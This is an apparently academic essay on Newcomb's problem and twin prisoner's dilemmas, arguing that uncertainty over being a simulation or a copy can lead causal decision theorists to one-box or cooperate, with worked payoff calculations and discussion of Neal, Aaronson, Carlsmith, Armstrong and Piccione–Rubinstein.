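Aaronson, a computer scientist, imagines a chooser whose mind wanders while he looks at the boxes. The predictor's arrogance reminds him of Andrew, a counselor at Camp Kirkville who once told him off for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to know about the memory and that it would come to mind at that moment.

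A person could base the choice on anything in their head, so Aaronson concludes that predicting it reliably is as hard as predicting everything else about them. He calls the task "you-complete", borrowing "complete" from computer science, where it describes a problem as hard as any in its class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. By that definition, the predictor's model is another you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. You can't find out whether you are the original or the simulation by pinching yourself, because the simulation does the same.

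The definition makes the argument short, but a skeptic who doubts that a predictive model has experiences will reject it. Neal reaches the same conclusion without this definition. He says that any part of our memories can affect what we do, so some choices can be predicted only by a being that knows nearly every detail of a person's memories and inclinations and uses them to simulate her. He then relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, to conclude that the simulation is conscious.

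### What taking one box is worth

The simulation never receives any money, and presumably stops existing soon after it chooses. Every figure here is therefore what the real chooser gets:

| | She is real, simulation took one | She is real, simulation took both | She is simulated, real chooser takes one | She is simulated, real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
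| **Takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Advantage of one box** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer the dominant act, so the causalist has to weigh the possibilities. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, then:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

If the chooser's credence c that she is the simulation is one half, the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever c exceeds 1 in 1,001. Philosophers disagree about how to set c, but this threshold is so low that they would rarely disagree about the choice. Neither the predictor's accuracy nor what she expects her counterpart to do affects the comparison.

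In Neal's version of the calculation, EDT also favors taking one box, by $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. When the accuracy is close to 100%, that is about twice the causal figure. There are two choosers, and each one's act is worth $499,500 on average. A causalist counts only what her own act brings about, while an evidentialist also counts what it indicates about the other chooser.

Nozick strengthened the case for taking both boxes by imagining that the chooser has a friend who can see inside them. Whatever the friend sees, he would want her to take both. Neal answers that if she is a simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise her to take one box.

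### Predictors that only know statistics

In his 2026 paper, Neal applies CDT to two kinds of predictor and gets opposite advice. One kind, which could exist today, sorts people into categories and relies on how often people in each category take one box.

Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor always predicts one box for people in the smaller category, and predicts it at random 13.9% of the time for people in the larger one. It will then correctly predict about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one box. To learn the proportions, an unscrupulous predictor could recruit people, use faked evidence to convince them that it already had a certain accuracy, and observe their choices. It would adjust the claimed accuracy and try again until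 it could achieve what it claimed.

A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that this could work. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, though no such program existed, and 65% took one box. Afterwards, they found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the psychologists tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it.

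Nobody in these scenarios is a simulation, so the chooser's act can't affect what is in the box, and CDT recommends taking both. Neal defends that advice by imagining a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. He argues that a resident who knew exactly how these facts connected her choice to the prediction would take both boxes, just as a person with the smoking lesion should smoke. Since she would take both whatever the connections were, she should also take both without knowing them.

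Prediction from a gene works the same way. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a gene with one variant that inclines people to take one box and another that inclines them to take two. Pollock thinks a chooser who has had her gene tested should take both boxes whatever the result, so she needn't pay $500 for the test. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that she faces a different problem before the test, because her choice is still evidence about what is in the box. Causal decision theorists don't count that evidence as a reason, so Ahmed's reply doesn't affect what CDT recommends.

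### Predictors that simulate, once or several times

Neal's other kind of predictor is right about 99.99% of the time. He thinks no method of sorting people into categories could be this accurate, because some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and body in great detail while she waits in an examination room. It would then have to simulate her deliberation and the room she deliberates in, faster than real time, and set up the boxes before she reaches them. Neal recommends taking only one box in this case, for the reasons already given.

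The advice changes slightly if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs three of them and goes by the majority. Neal supposes that all four versions of the chooser, three simulated and one real, deliberately randomize, each taking one box with probability p. A simulated choice changes the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Since three of the four versions are simulations:

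Advantage of one box = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

If every version is certain to take one box, a chooser's expected gain from taking one box rather than both is −$250. No single simulation can then change the majority, so taking both boxes loses her nothing if she is simulated and gains her $1,000 if she is real. The two options have equal expected value when each version takes one box with probability p = 0.999833, which means taking both about once in 6,000 times. Compared with always taking one box, the real chooser then gains about 17 cents on average from the transparent box. She loses about 8 cents because two simulations will occasionally take both boxes, which leaves her opaque box empty. Neal gives the net gain as eight cents and thinks even this refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who necessarily makes one choice.

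The formula also gives −$250 when p is zero. A chooser who expects all the other versions to take both boxes has no causal reason to take only one, because her vote alone can't change the majority. If every version reasons this way, the real chooser leaves with $1,000. CDT therefore guarantees one-boxing with a single simulation, but with three, the choice also depends on what she expects the other versions to do.

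### Whether accurate prediction really requires a simulation

The letter-counting example shows that a predictor would need a simulation to be right about every possible chooser, but most people don't count letters. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor only has to foresee one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another doubted that people can base their decisions on arbitrary features of their experience. Aaronson answered that the predictor must simulate whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and so must create another instance of the chooser, at least for the moment of choosing. This weaker claim allows a much cruder model of someone whose choice is sensitive to very little.

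Predictions based on categories can also be more than 77% accurate. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody else ever does. The predictor can then be right about 94% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. If 90% of the small category took one box, accuracy could reach almost 99%. The choosers must not know their own category, or they could work out what was probably in the box, but a category defined by brain volume or an obscure gene would meet that condition. High accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of simulation. Accuracy of 99.99% would be stronger evidence, since a predictor without a simulation could not achieve it if more than one chooser in 5,000 was as unpredictable as a coin toss.

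The argument could also undermine itself. The reader who raised the objection about the brain pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then fill the box for nearly everyone, and they would do better to take both. A causalist who has settled on one box for Aaronson's reasons is easier to predict than someone counting letters, so she has less reason to think that anyone is simulating her.

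Even a slight suspicion that she is the simulation can be reason enough to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor runs a simulation, and that if it does, she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Her credence that she is the simulation is then 0.5%, and taking one box is worth $4,005 more than taking both. Neal sets aside choosers who merely suspect a simulation, but they matter for his advice about statistical predictors. A chooser should follow that advice only if she puts the chance of a simulation below about 0.2%. A chance that low is easy to accept with today's technology, but harder to accept for the mysterious beings in most versions of the story.

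Physics may prevent anyone from simulating a human being this well. Quantum states can't be copied without disturbing them, so a perfect simulation is impossible even in principle, and it is uncertain whether a coarser one would be accurate enough. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes a large unsolved scientific problem, which is whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a brain. Neal guesses that one could create a conscious being quite similar to the chooser, but that for some people this being would often choose differently than they do. If he is right, near-perfect predictors of human beings don't exist. The argument would still apply to computer programs, which are easy to copy exactly.

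### Whether the simulation has experiences

Neal assumes functionalism without defending it. If functionalism is false, a detailed simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. A chooser who knows she has experiences would then know she isn't the simulation. Neal thinks she should treat the predictor like one that uses categories and take both boxes.

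A similar problem arises if the predictor uses a model that is too crude to be conscious but much more detailed than a list of categories. Neal admits that it is hard to tell whether such models exist without a better understanding of consciousness. If they do, CDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses one. FDT might still recommend taking only one box, since the model could contain the chooser's decision procedure without having any experiences. Where the simulation is conscious, he considers FDT superfluous because CDT already gives the same advice.

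The argument doesn't need functionalism when the chooser is a program. A duplicate running on the same kind of machine presumably has the same experiences as the original, if either has any, so the original can't use experience to tell which one it is. The argument then requires only that nothing in the program's inputs or memory indicates whether it is the original or the duplicate.

### Whether a simulated chooser breaks the rules

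Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem requires choosers to believe that they know how the game works. A chooser who might be a simulation isn't sure that the predictor has already set up the boxes, so one could object that she isn't facing Newcomb's problem. Neal accepts either answer. If Newcomb's problem excludes simulated choosers, he thinks a near-perfect version is impossible. If it allows them, CDT recommends taking one box. Either way, if a near-perfect predictor has to simulate the chooser, the strong intuition that one should take one box against such a predictor is no longer evidence against CDT.

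A two-boxer might try to restore the puzzle by having the predictor tell the chooser that she is real. To predict how she will respond, the predictor has to tell the simulation the same thing, so hearing it doesn't help either of them work out which one she is. If only the real chooser hears it, she should take both boxes, but the predictor has simulated someone in a different situation. Neal similarly argues that if the simulations are conscious but flawed enough to notice that something is wrong, they should take one box and the real chooser should take both, so the predictor wouldn't be accurate.

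### Whether a causalist has independent reason to accept the argument

The argument uses CDT's formula unchanged. The states that the agent holds fixed now include whether she is the real chooser or the simulation, which her act can't influence. If she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real one. The argument therefore still judges acts only by their effects. It also gives no reason to avoid smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because whether the smoker has the lesion doesn't depend on a simulation of her choice.

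*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student who thought of the argument independently, drew the objection that CDT can't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. The student replied that the predictor scans the real agent, runs the simulation, sees what it chooses and sets up the boxes before the real agent chooses, so no cause comes after its effect. A commenter added that people are often unsure of their place in the world. For example, someone might know that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has already made a decision that their act could influence, and neither kind of ignorance causes trouble for CDT.

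Neal's 2006 paper presents the argument as a lesson about thought experiments. People accept a fantastic assumption, such as a nearly infallible predictor, and then reason as though the rest of the world were ordinary. He thinks John Searle made this mistake with the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following a computer program's rules. To run such a program in his head, the man would have to be about a billion times faster than any real person, so we can't rely on our ordinary ideas about what he could fail to notice. Likewise, anyone who grants that the predictor is nearly perfect, whether they favor taking one box or both, should ask how it does this and whether the answer affects what the chooser knows.

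*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* extends the argument beyond Newcomb's problem to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives her $1,000,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after tails. An agent who is asked for the $100 would ordinarily refuse on causal grounds. But if there is an even chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running after heads, the expected value of paying is $499,950 higher than that of refusing. Some causalists will find this conclusion harder to accept than one-boxing, but it follows from the same premises.

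### Whose money the simulation wants

The simulated chooser gains nothing by taking one box, so she has a reason to do it only if she cares how much the real chooser receives. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* calls this concern a possible "failure point" of the theory, though also something one would want to build into such an agent. Aaronson treats it as part of the problem's setup that even a simulated chooser aims to maximize the real one's earnings. Neal suggested in 2006 that the simulation might sympathize with the real chooser, or that the chooser might have planned all along to give the money to charity.

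The charity version is the cleanest, because the chooser wants the same thing whether she is real or simulated. *Original-directed* preferences, which all copies share and which concern the payoff of one fixed individual, have the same effect. If the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she has sufficient reason to take one box provided that, if she were simulated, she would value a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. The threshold is the same in the donation game, where concern is enough by itself. In Newcomb's problem the chooser must also think she might be simulated, because if she knows she is real, she has nobody else to help.

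Neal accepts that the argument fails without such concern. An indifferent simulation will be terminated whatever it does, so a chooser who would be indifferent if simulated should decide as though she were real, and under CDT she should then take both boxes. He doubts that such indifference is coherent, but something close to it is stipulated in the donation game.

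## Not knowing which copy one is in the prisoner's dilemma

A simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem gives up nothing by taking one box, because she will never have any money. In the donation game, however, both programs really exist and each has its own account. One program is the original and the other is a duplicate of it. Suppose each thinks it is equally likely to be either one. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that this uncertainty gives a causalist no reason to cooperate. This is right for selfish copies, but copies with other preferences may have such a reason.

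### The donation game at even credence

An indexically selfish agent wants money for herself, whichever program she is. Cooperating costs her the $1,000 she could have taken, whether she is the original or the duplicate. So under CDT she defects, however she divides her credence between the two.

Now give both programs original-directed preferences, so that each wants the original's account to be as large as possible and cares nothing for the duplicate's. If the agent is the original, cooperating costs that account $1,000. If she is the duplicate, cooperating adds $1,000,000 to it, and the $1,000 she gives up was of no value to her anyway. At even credence:

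U(cooperate) − U(defect) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This figure and the threshold are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a simulation. She should cooperate if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that she is the duplicate.

Finally, suppose each program cares equally about both accounts. If either program cooperates, it takes $1,000 from one account and adds $1,000,000 to the other, so the total rises by $999,000. This holds whether or not the program knows which one it is.

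| What the agent wants | Gain from cooperating if she is the original | Gain if she is the duplicate | Expected gain at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for herself | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Money for the original | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |
| Money for both equally | +$999,000 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |

Uncertainty about identity affects the choice only when the agent wants money for the original rather than for whichever program she is. If she is equally likely to be either program, she gives each account half the weight. She therefore chooses as if she wanted to raise the average of the two accounts, and $499,500 is half of $999,000.

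Copies with original-directed preferences would do even better if they knew which one they were. The original would defect and the duplicate would cooperate, leaving $1,001,000 in the account they both care about. When neither knows, both cooperate and the account holds $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less.

A duplicate might also care about both its own money and the original's. Suppose the agent would be selfish as the original, but as the duplicate would value a dollar for the original at λ dollars for herself. At even credence, her expected gain from cooperating is λ × $500,000 − $1,000, so cooperating is better if she would value the original's dollar at more than a fifth of a cent. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was only a tenth of a cent, because a simulation has no money of its own to lose.

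The argument therefore depends mainly on the agent's preferences. A selfish causal decision theorist won't cooperate, however unsure it is which copy it is, while an agent that cares enough about the other program will cooperate even if it knows which copy it is.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Exact copies can want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains this with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They express their view in the same words but disagree about which country should win a war. Selfish copies disagree in the same way, since each wants everything for "me". Original-directed copies agree about which outcomes are better because their preference refers to a particular individual rather than to "me".

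Armstrong shows that such differences can change what copies should do even outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget Monday. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed tails. Armstrong instead asks how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

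Let the price be x pounds. If Beauty is devoted to some cause outside herself, she adds up the profits from every awakening, so buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, which is positive below about 67 pence. If she instead cares about the average welfare of her awakenings, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, and she should pay only up to 50 pence.

Selfishness can mean more than one thing here. Armstrong imagines two agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for who they are. If a coin lands tails, both exist. If it lands heads, only one does, and each is equally likely to be that one. Neither cares about the other when both exist. If Beauty identifies herself with her body, a world containing only Snow White doesn't matter to her, and she should pay up to 67 pence. If she identifies herself with her mind, she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, and she should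 pay up to 50 pence. Armstrong thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that agents can commit their future selves, provided those selves will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. The second is that two agents facing the same choice should choose alike even if only one had an earlier self who could have made a commitment. These two are enough for agents who share a goal. Selfish copies don't share one, so for them he adds a third principle, that agents should choose the same way in two situations if both offer the same possible combinations of choices, with the same payoffs to each agent. Combinations in which identical copies choose differently do not count as possible.

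Under the added principle, selfish copies should cooperate in the donation game. If both copies make the same choice, each gets $1,000,000 for cooperating or $1,000 for defecting. Copies who care about their average winnings face the same two payoffs and cooperate, so selfish copies should too. But this argument ignores the mismatched outcomes, which are the only ones that selfish and caring copies value differently. Armstrong acknowledges that a causalist could reject the principle because it seems to build in evidential decision theory. He answers that all selfish agents, including causalists, would want others to follow it, so they might regard it as a deal. However, a causalist can want her copy to keep that deal and still see no benefit in keeping it herself.

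Armstrong's full theory also covers agents who aren't identical. He calls a belief about how two agents' choices are related a *self-confirming linking* if it comes true when both hold it and act on it. If both players in the donation game believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If both believe that they will choose differently, each expects $1,001,000 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both defect, which makes the belief false. Agents who follow anthropic decision theory look for self-confirming linkings and adopt them with anyone who will do the same.

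Armstrong points out that CDT can be described in this way too. If each player believes the other will choose as though their decisions were independent, both defect, as each expected. The causalist's belief is therefore just as accurate as the cooperator's, though she ends up with less money. Armstrong recommends his theory for the gains it brings and does not claim it is the ideal theory of rational choice. He also says that causal decision theorists won't cooperate in such cases, so his theory is a rival to CDT and not a way for causalists to justify cooperating.

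### Reasons to care about the original

A causalist who uses the argument from uncertain identity needs a reason to think the duplicate would care about the original's money. One possible reason is that the agent, a computer program, formed its preferences before it was copied, and that copying preserved them. Whether it did depends on how the program represents its goal. If the goal contains the number of a particular bank account, the duplicate will want money in that account, but if the goal is to fill "my account", the duplicate will want money in its own.

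Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- The agent can value its own perceptions. Each copy then cares only about what it will itself perceive, so it is indexically selfish and defects.
- The agent can have a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of one individual. If the description fits only the original, both copies have original-directed preferences.
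- The agent can start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anybody who did not make the same one.

An agent of the last kind is selfish in ordinary life but would still care about an exact copy when it chooses, because two copies with identical inputs have made all the same observations. A causalist with these preferences would therefore cooperate. If one copy then saw a blue wall and the other a green one, they would stop caring about each other.

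Dai doubts that the fixed description is how human selfishness began, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter suggests that the brain may only need a pointer to the person it belongs to, like a stored position in a computer's files, which refers to something else on a computer with different files. By the same reasoning, a duplicate with such a pointer would care about itself, and copying would turn the original's self-concern into indexical selfishness.

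An agent who foresees this has a reason to change her preferences before she is copied. In an example from the same discussion, someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, an egoist wants that copy to choose the two units for the other, but once it exists, it will choose the one unit for itself, so she would want to become a different kind of agent first. In the donation game, an agent who cares about the original's winnings could give herself original-directed preferences on Monday. If the two programs won't know which is which, the change is worth $999,000, the same as a binding commitment. If they will know, it is worth $1,000,000. But a change of preferences is just another kind of commitment, and it can't affect a copy that already exists.

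Personal identity doesn't offer better support for the duplicate caring specially about the original. If identity follows the body, the original is the same agent who existed before the copying, and the duplicate is a new agent. That could explain why the earlier agent cared specially about the original, but not why a selfish duplicate should. If identity follows psychology, the original and the duplicate continue the earlier agent equally well, so she has as much reason to care about one as the other.

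In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares holds that exact copies are both "you" and compares them to someone about to look at a quantum coin. That person will split into one who sees heads and one who sees tails, but is not yet either one rather than the other. If this view makes an agent care about both programs, she should cooperate, but not because of any credence about which one she is, since on this view there is no fact about which one she is. Theories of identity can therefore support concern for oneself or for both copies, but they don't explain why a duplicate would care only about the original.

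Such preferences arise most naturally when both programs work for the same person. An owner might write a program to earn money for her, and a rival might copy it and connect the copy to someone else's account. If the program's goal names the owner, the copy will still want to send her the million. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who design AI systems have to decide where one agent ends and another begins, and what each agent should maximize. They can therefore choose original-directed preferences for reasons unrelated to the donation game. If both accounts belonged to the same owner, however, each program would have reason to cooperate even if it knew which one it was.

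Cooper and colleagues also assume a shared goal when they extend the simulation argument to twins. In their example, Dorothea considers that she may be a simulation on which her twin's choice depends, but even then she wants a good outcome for the real Dorothea. This assumption is reasonable for an agent with a fixed purpose, but it does not hold for a duplicate that has its own account and wants money for itself.

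### Carlsmith's objections and the causalist's replies

Carlsmith raises four objections to using uncertainty about identity to defend causal decision theory. He argues that this uncertainty doesn't help selfish agents, that it doesn't help in twin prisoner's dilemmas generally, that many similar cases involve no simulation, and that this uncertainty isn't what makes cooperating seem right to him.

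He illustrates the problem of selfishness with Newcomb's problem, where Neal also accepts that the argument fails if the simulation is indifferent. Suppose the chooser is selfish, equally likely to be real or simulated, and 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes. Taking one box is then worth $5,000 to her and taking both is worth $5,500, because she gets nothing either way if she is simulated.

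A causalist may answer that the simulation ought to care about the real chooser. Carlsmith replies that this criticizes the agent's preferences, which decision theorists don't usually do. But the causalist can appeal to the same principle. If decision theory has to accept whatever people want, it shouldn't be blamed when selfish people do badly because of their selfishness.

Schwarz develops this reply using the example of a woman named Twinky and her clone. Each goes to prison for one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz thinks selfish twins should confess, but he would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others than one that follows functional decision theory. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent cuts their combined sentence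 from ten years to two if the clone stays silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses. She therefore has a reason to stay silent without changing her decision theory. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have produced cooperation by making people care about each other.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks selfish copies treat each other badly, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's complaint that they do badly by their own selfish standards. Each wants money for herself and gets $1,000, when both would have had $1,000,000 if they had cooperated. The causalist can still say that each copy did the best she could with what she could influence, but that is the orthodox defense of defecting, and not knowing which copy she is adds nothing to it.

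The objection about twin dilemmas is that the players in the donation game are selfish by stipulation, so the argument fails in the case that Carlsmith considers among the strongest reasons to reject CDT. The best reply is to question the stipulation. Neal doubts that anyone could coherently be indifferent to a being nearly identical to herself, and Armstrong thinks selfishness is unstable. These doubts have some force for human beings, whose concern for their own future may depend on psychological similarity, but less for computer programs. Somebody could write a program that maximizes the balance it will later read from its own account, and then copy the program. Each copy would have a definite goal that didn't include the other's balance.

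Carlsmith also describes copies who know which one they are, because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one. If the color doesn't affect how they reason, their choices may still match almost perfectly, and he thinks they should still cooperate. Cooper and colleagues mention the same difficulty for twins whose shoes are different colors. An agent who can see her own shoes would not normally think she might be the twin, so uncertainty about identity gives her no causal reason to cooperate.

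The hats change the behavior only of copies with original-directed preferences. Selfish copies defect with or without hats, and copies who care equally about both accounts cooperate either way. Copies with original-directed preferences do better with the hats, since the original can safely take the extra $1,000. A causalist may therefore say that the hats harm no one for whom the argument worked without them.

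Another of Carlsmith's variations is harder for the causalist to answer. The authorities change one copy's values during the copying, so that one wants to create flourishing utopias and the other wants to make paperclips. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other's project or keep $1,000 for its own, and their choices still match closely. Each project would get far more if both cooperated, but CDT tells both to defect. The causalist can't blame this result on selfishness, because the first copy isn't selfish, and she can't tell that copy to care more about the other's goal, because it has no reason to value paperclips. She can only question whether agents with such different values would choose alike, or accept that both should defect.

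Carlsmith makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor might rely on genes or on observations of many similar people. A causalist who agrees with Neal that one should take both boxes against such predictors won't regard the simulation argument's limited scope as a defect. Carlsmith needs a separate reason to take one box in those cases, and can't assume that a good theory must recommend it.

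Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the possibility of being a simulation isn't what makes people want to cooperate or take one box. He imagines practicing Newcomb's problem with play money. The opaque box is full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both. He tries to trick the predictor by changing his mind at the last moment, but it never works. By the time he plays for real money, he is convinced that taking one box will make him rich, and his conviction doesn't depend on whether he might be a simulation.

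A causalist can reply that an argument may justify a choice even if something else first made the choice attractive. Carlsmith also grants that the practice rounds are most persuasive when the predictor can anticipate any method of choosing, however arbitrary. Aaronson and Neal think that in these cases the predictor would need a detailed simulation. The intuition may therefore be strongest where their argument is most likely to apply, even if people who have the intuition never think about simulations.

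This explanation works less well for copies. Two exact copies match without anyone simulating either one, and telling them apart by their hats does little to make defecting seem sensible. A causalist might suggest instead that people who favor cooperating are really thinking about which commitment would have been best before the copying. Carlsmith denies that this is his reason. He thinks an agent could make the same argument for cooperating whether or not the copying had happened yet, because either way she would be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand.

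## Self-locating beliefs that lead causalists to the best policy

If neither copy knows which one it is, a causalist with original-directed preferences cooperates on Wednesday, as she would have bound herself to do on Monday. The Monday and Wednesday perspectives agree in many other problems too. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) proves that a causalist with suitable self-locating beliefs has no reason to depart from the plan that was best in advance. The paper is about forgetful people, but someone who makes the same decision twice and can't remember the first time is in much the same position as two copies who share a goal.

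### The absentminded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

He therefore has to follow the same *policy* at both exits, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If he continues with probability p, making a fresh random draw at each exit, his expected payoff is:

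J(p) = p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

His expected payoff, judged before he sets out, is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Setting p = 2/3 is therefore his *ex ante optimal* policy.

Suppose he adopts it and reaches an exit. To decide whether to stick to the policy, he needs a credence that this is the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein use the proportion he would find if he made the trip many times. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five exits he reaches are first exits. A causalist then compares his present acts, assuming that he follows the policy at the other exit:

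U(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

U(continue) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The acts are equally good, so he may as well follow the random draw. This policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it.

He gets a different answer if he keeps the credence of 3/5 but imagines changing his behavior at both exits at once. He would then prefer to continue with probability 1/3. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when he plans ahead, rather than 1.33. Piccione and Rubinstein found it paradoxical that he would want to change his plan, since he knew he would reach an exit and his preferences are the same as before.

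### Why the best policy is ratifiable

*Generalized thirding* applies the same frequency rule to copies. Call any situation in which a copy has to choose a decision point. The agent's credence that she is at a given decision point s is:

P(s) = expected number of copies at s ÷ expected number of copies at all decision points

The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Since each outcome has a probability of one half, the expected number of awakenings is one half from heads and one from tails, so the rule gives heads a credence of one third.

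Suppose every copy cooperates with probability p, and let J(p) be the ex ante expected payoff. The proof compares the causal gain from an act with the slope of J.

1. Let G(s) be the gain from cooperating instead of defecting at s, if all the other copies keep to the policy.
2. Let n(s) be the expected number of copies at s. If the probability of cooperating rises by a tiny amount e at s alone, J rises by e × n(s) × G(s).
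3. If it rises by e everywhere, J rises by the sum of these amounts, apart from a small error. The error comes from cases where two copies both act differently because of the change, and their probability is proportional to e².
4. The slope of J is therefore the sum over s of n(s) × G(s).
5. Under generalized thirding, the agent's credence in being at s is n(s) ÷ N, where N is the expected number of copies at all decision points. Her expected causal gain from cooperating is therefore the same sum divided by N.

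Causal gain from cooperating = slope of J at p ÷ N

If the best policy has p between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, since otherwise a small change in p would improve the payoff. If the best policy is always to cooperate, the slope can't be negative, and if it is never to cooperate, the slope can't be positive. In each case the agent sees no gain in departing from the policy, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with the exact condition, which is that a policy is ratifiable if and only if a slight shift toward any act would not raise the ex ante payoff. The argument assumes that all the copies want the same thing, as copies with original-directed preferences do, and that they are linked only by following the same policy.

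In the donation game, the original's account gains $1,000,000 if the duplicate cooperates and $1,000 if the original defects. If each copy cooperates with probability p:

J(p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The slope is $999,000 at every p. There are two copies, so the causal gain from cooperating is half that, $499,500, which matches the direct calculation at even credence. Because the gain is always positive, cooperating with certainty is the only ratifiable policy.

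In the donation game, each copy's act changes the account by the same amount whatever the other copy does. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) calls such games *additive* and proves that a causalist who uses thirding always maximizes her ex ante payoff in them. Newcomb's problem with one simulation is also additive, but the driver's problem is not, because he reaches the second exit only if he doesn't take the first.

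### When the number of copies is uncertain

In the donation game, both copies certainly exist, so a copy does not need thirding to split her credence evenly between being one or the other. The choice of rule matters when the number of copies is uncertain. The main alternative to thirding is *halfing*. A halfer keeps the probabilities that the possible worlds had before the experiment, ruling out only those in which nobody has her present evidence, and then divides each world's probability among the copies in it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, she gives a credence of one half to heads and one quarter to each of the two awakenings after tails.

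Cooper and colleagues show how the rules come apart in Newcomb's problem. Their predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the chooser and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. On heads it runs no simulation and fills the box at random, so overall it is right 75% of the time. With the usual million, halfers and thirders both take one box. To see them disagree, suppose the prize is only $2,500, while the transparent box still holds $1,000. The ex ante payoffs are:

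J(one box) = 1/2 × $2,500 + 1/2 × $1,250 = $1,875

J(both boxes) = 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $2,250 = $1,625

Taking one box is better by $250. A causalist who wants the real chooser to have the money considers three positions she might be in:

| Position | Gain from taking one box | Credence under thirding | Credence under halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Real, after tails | −$1,000 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
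| Simulated, after tails | +$2,500 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

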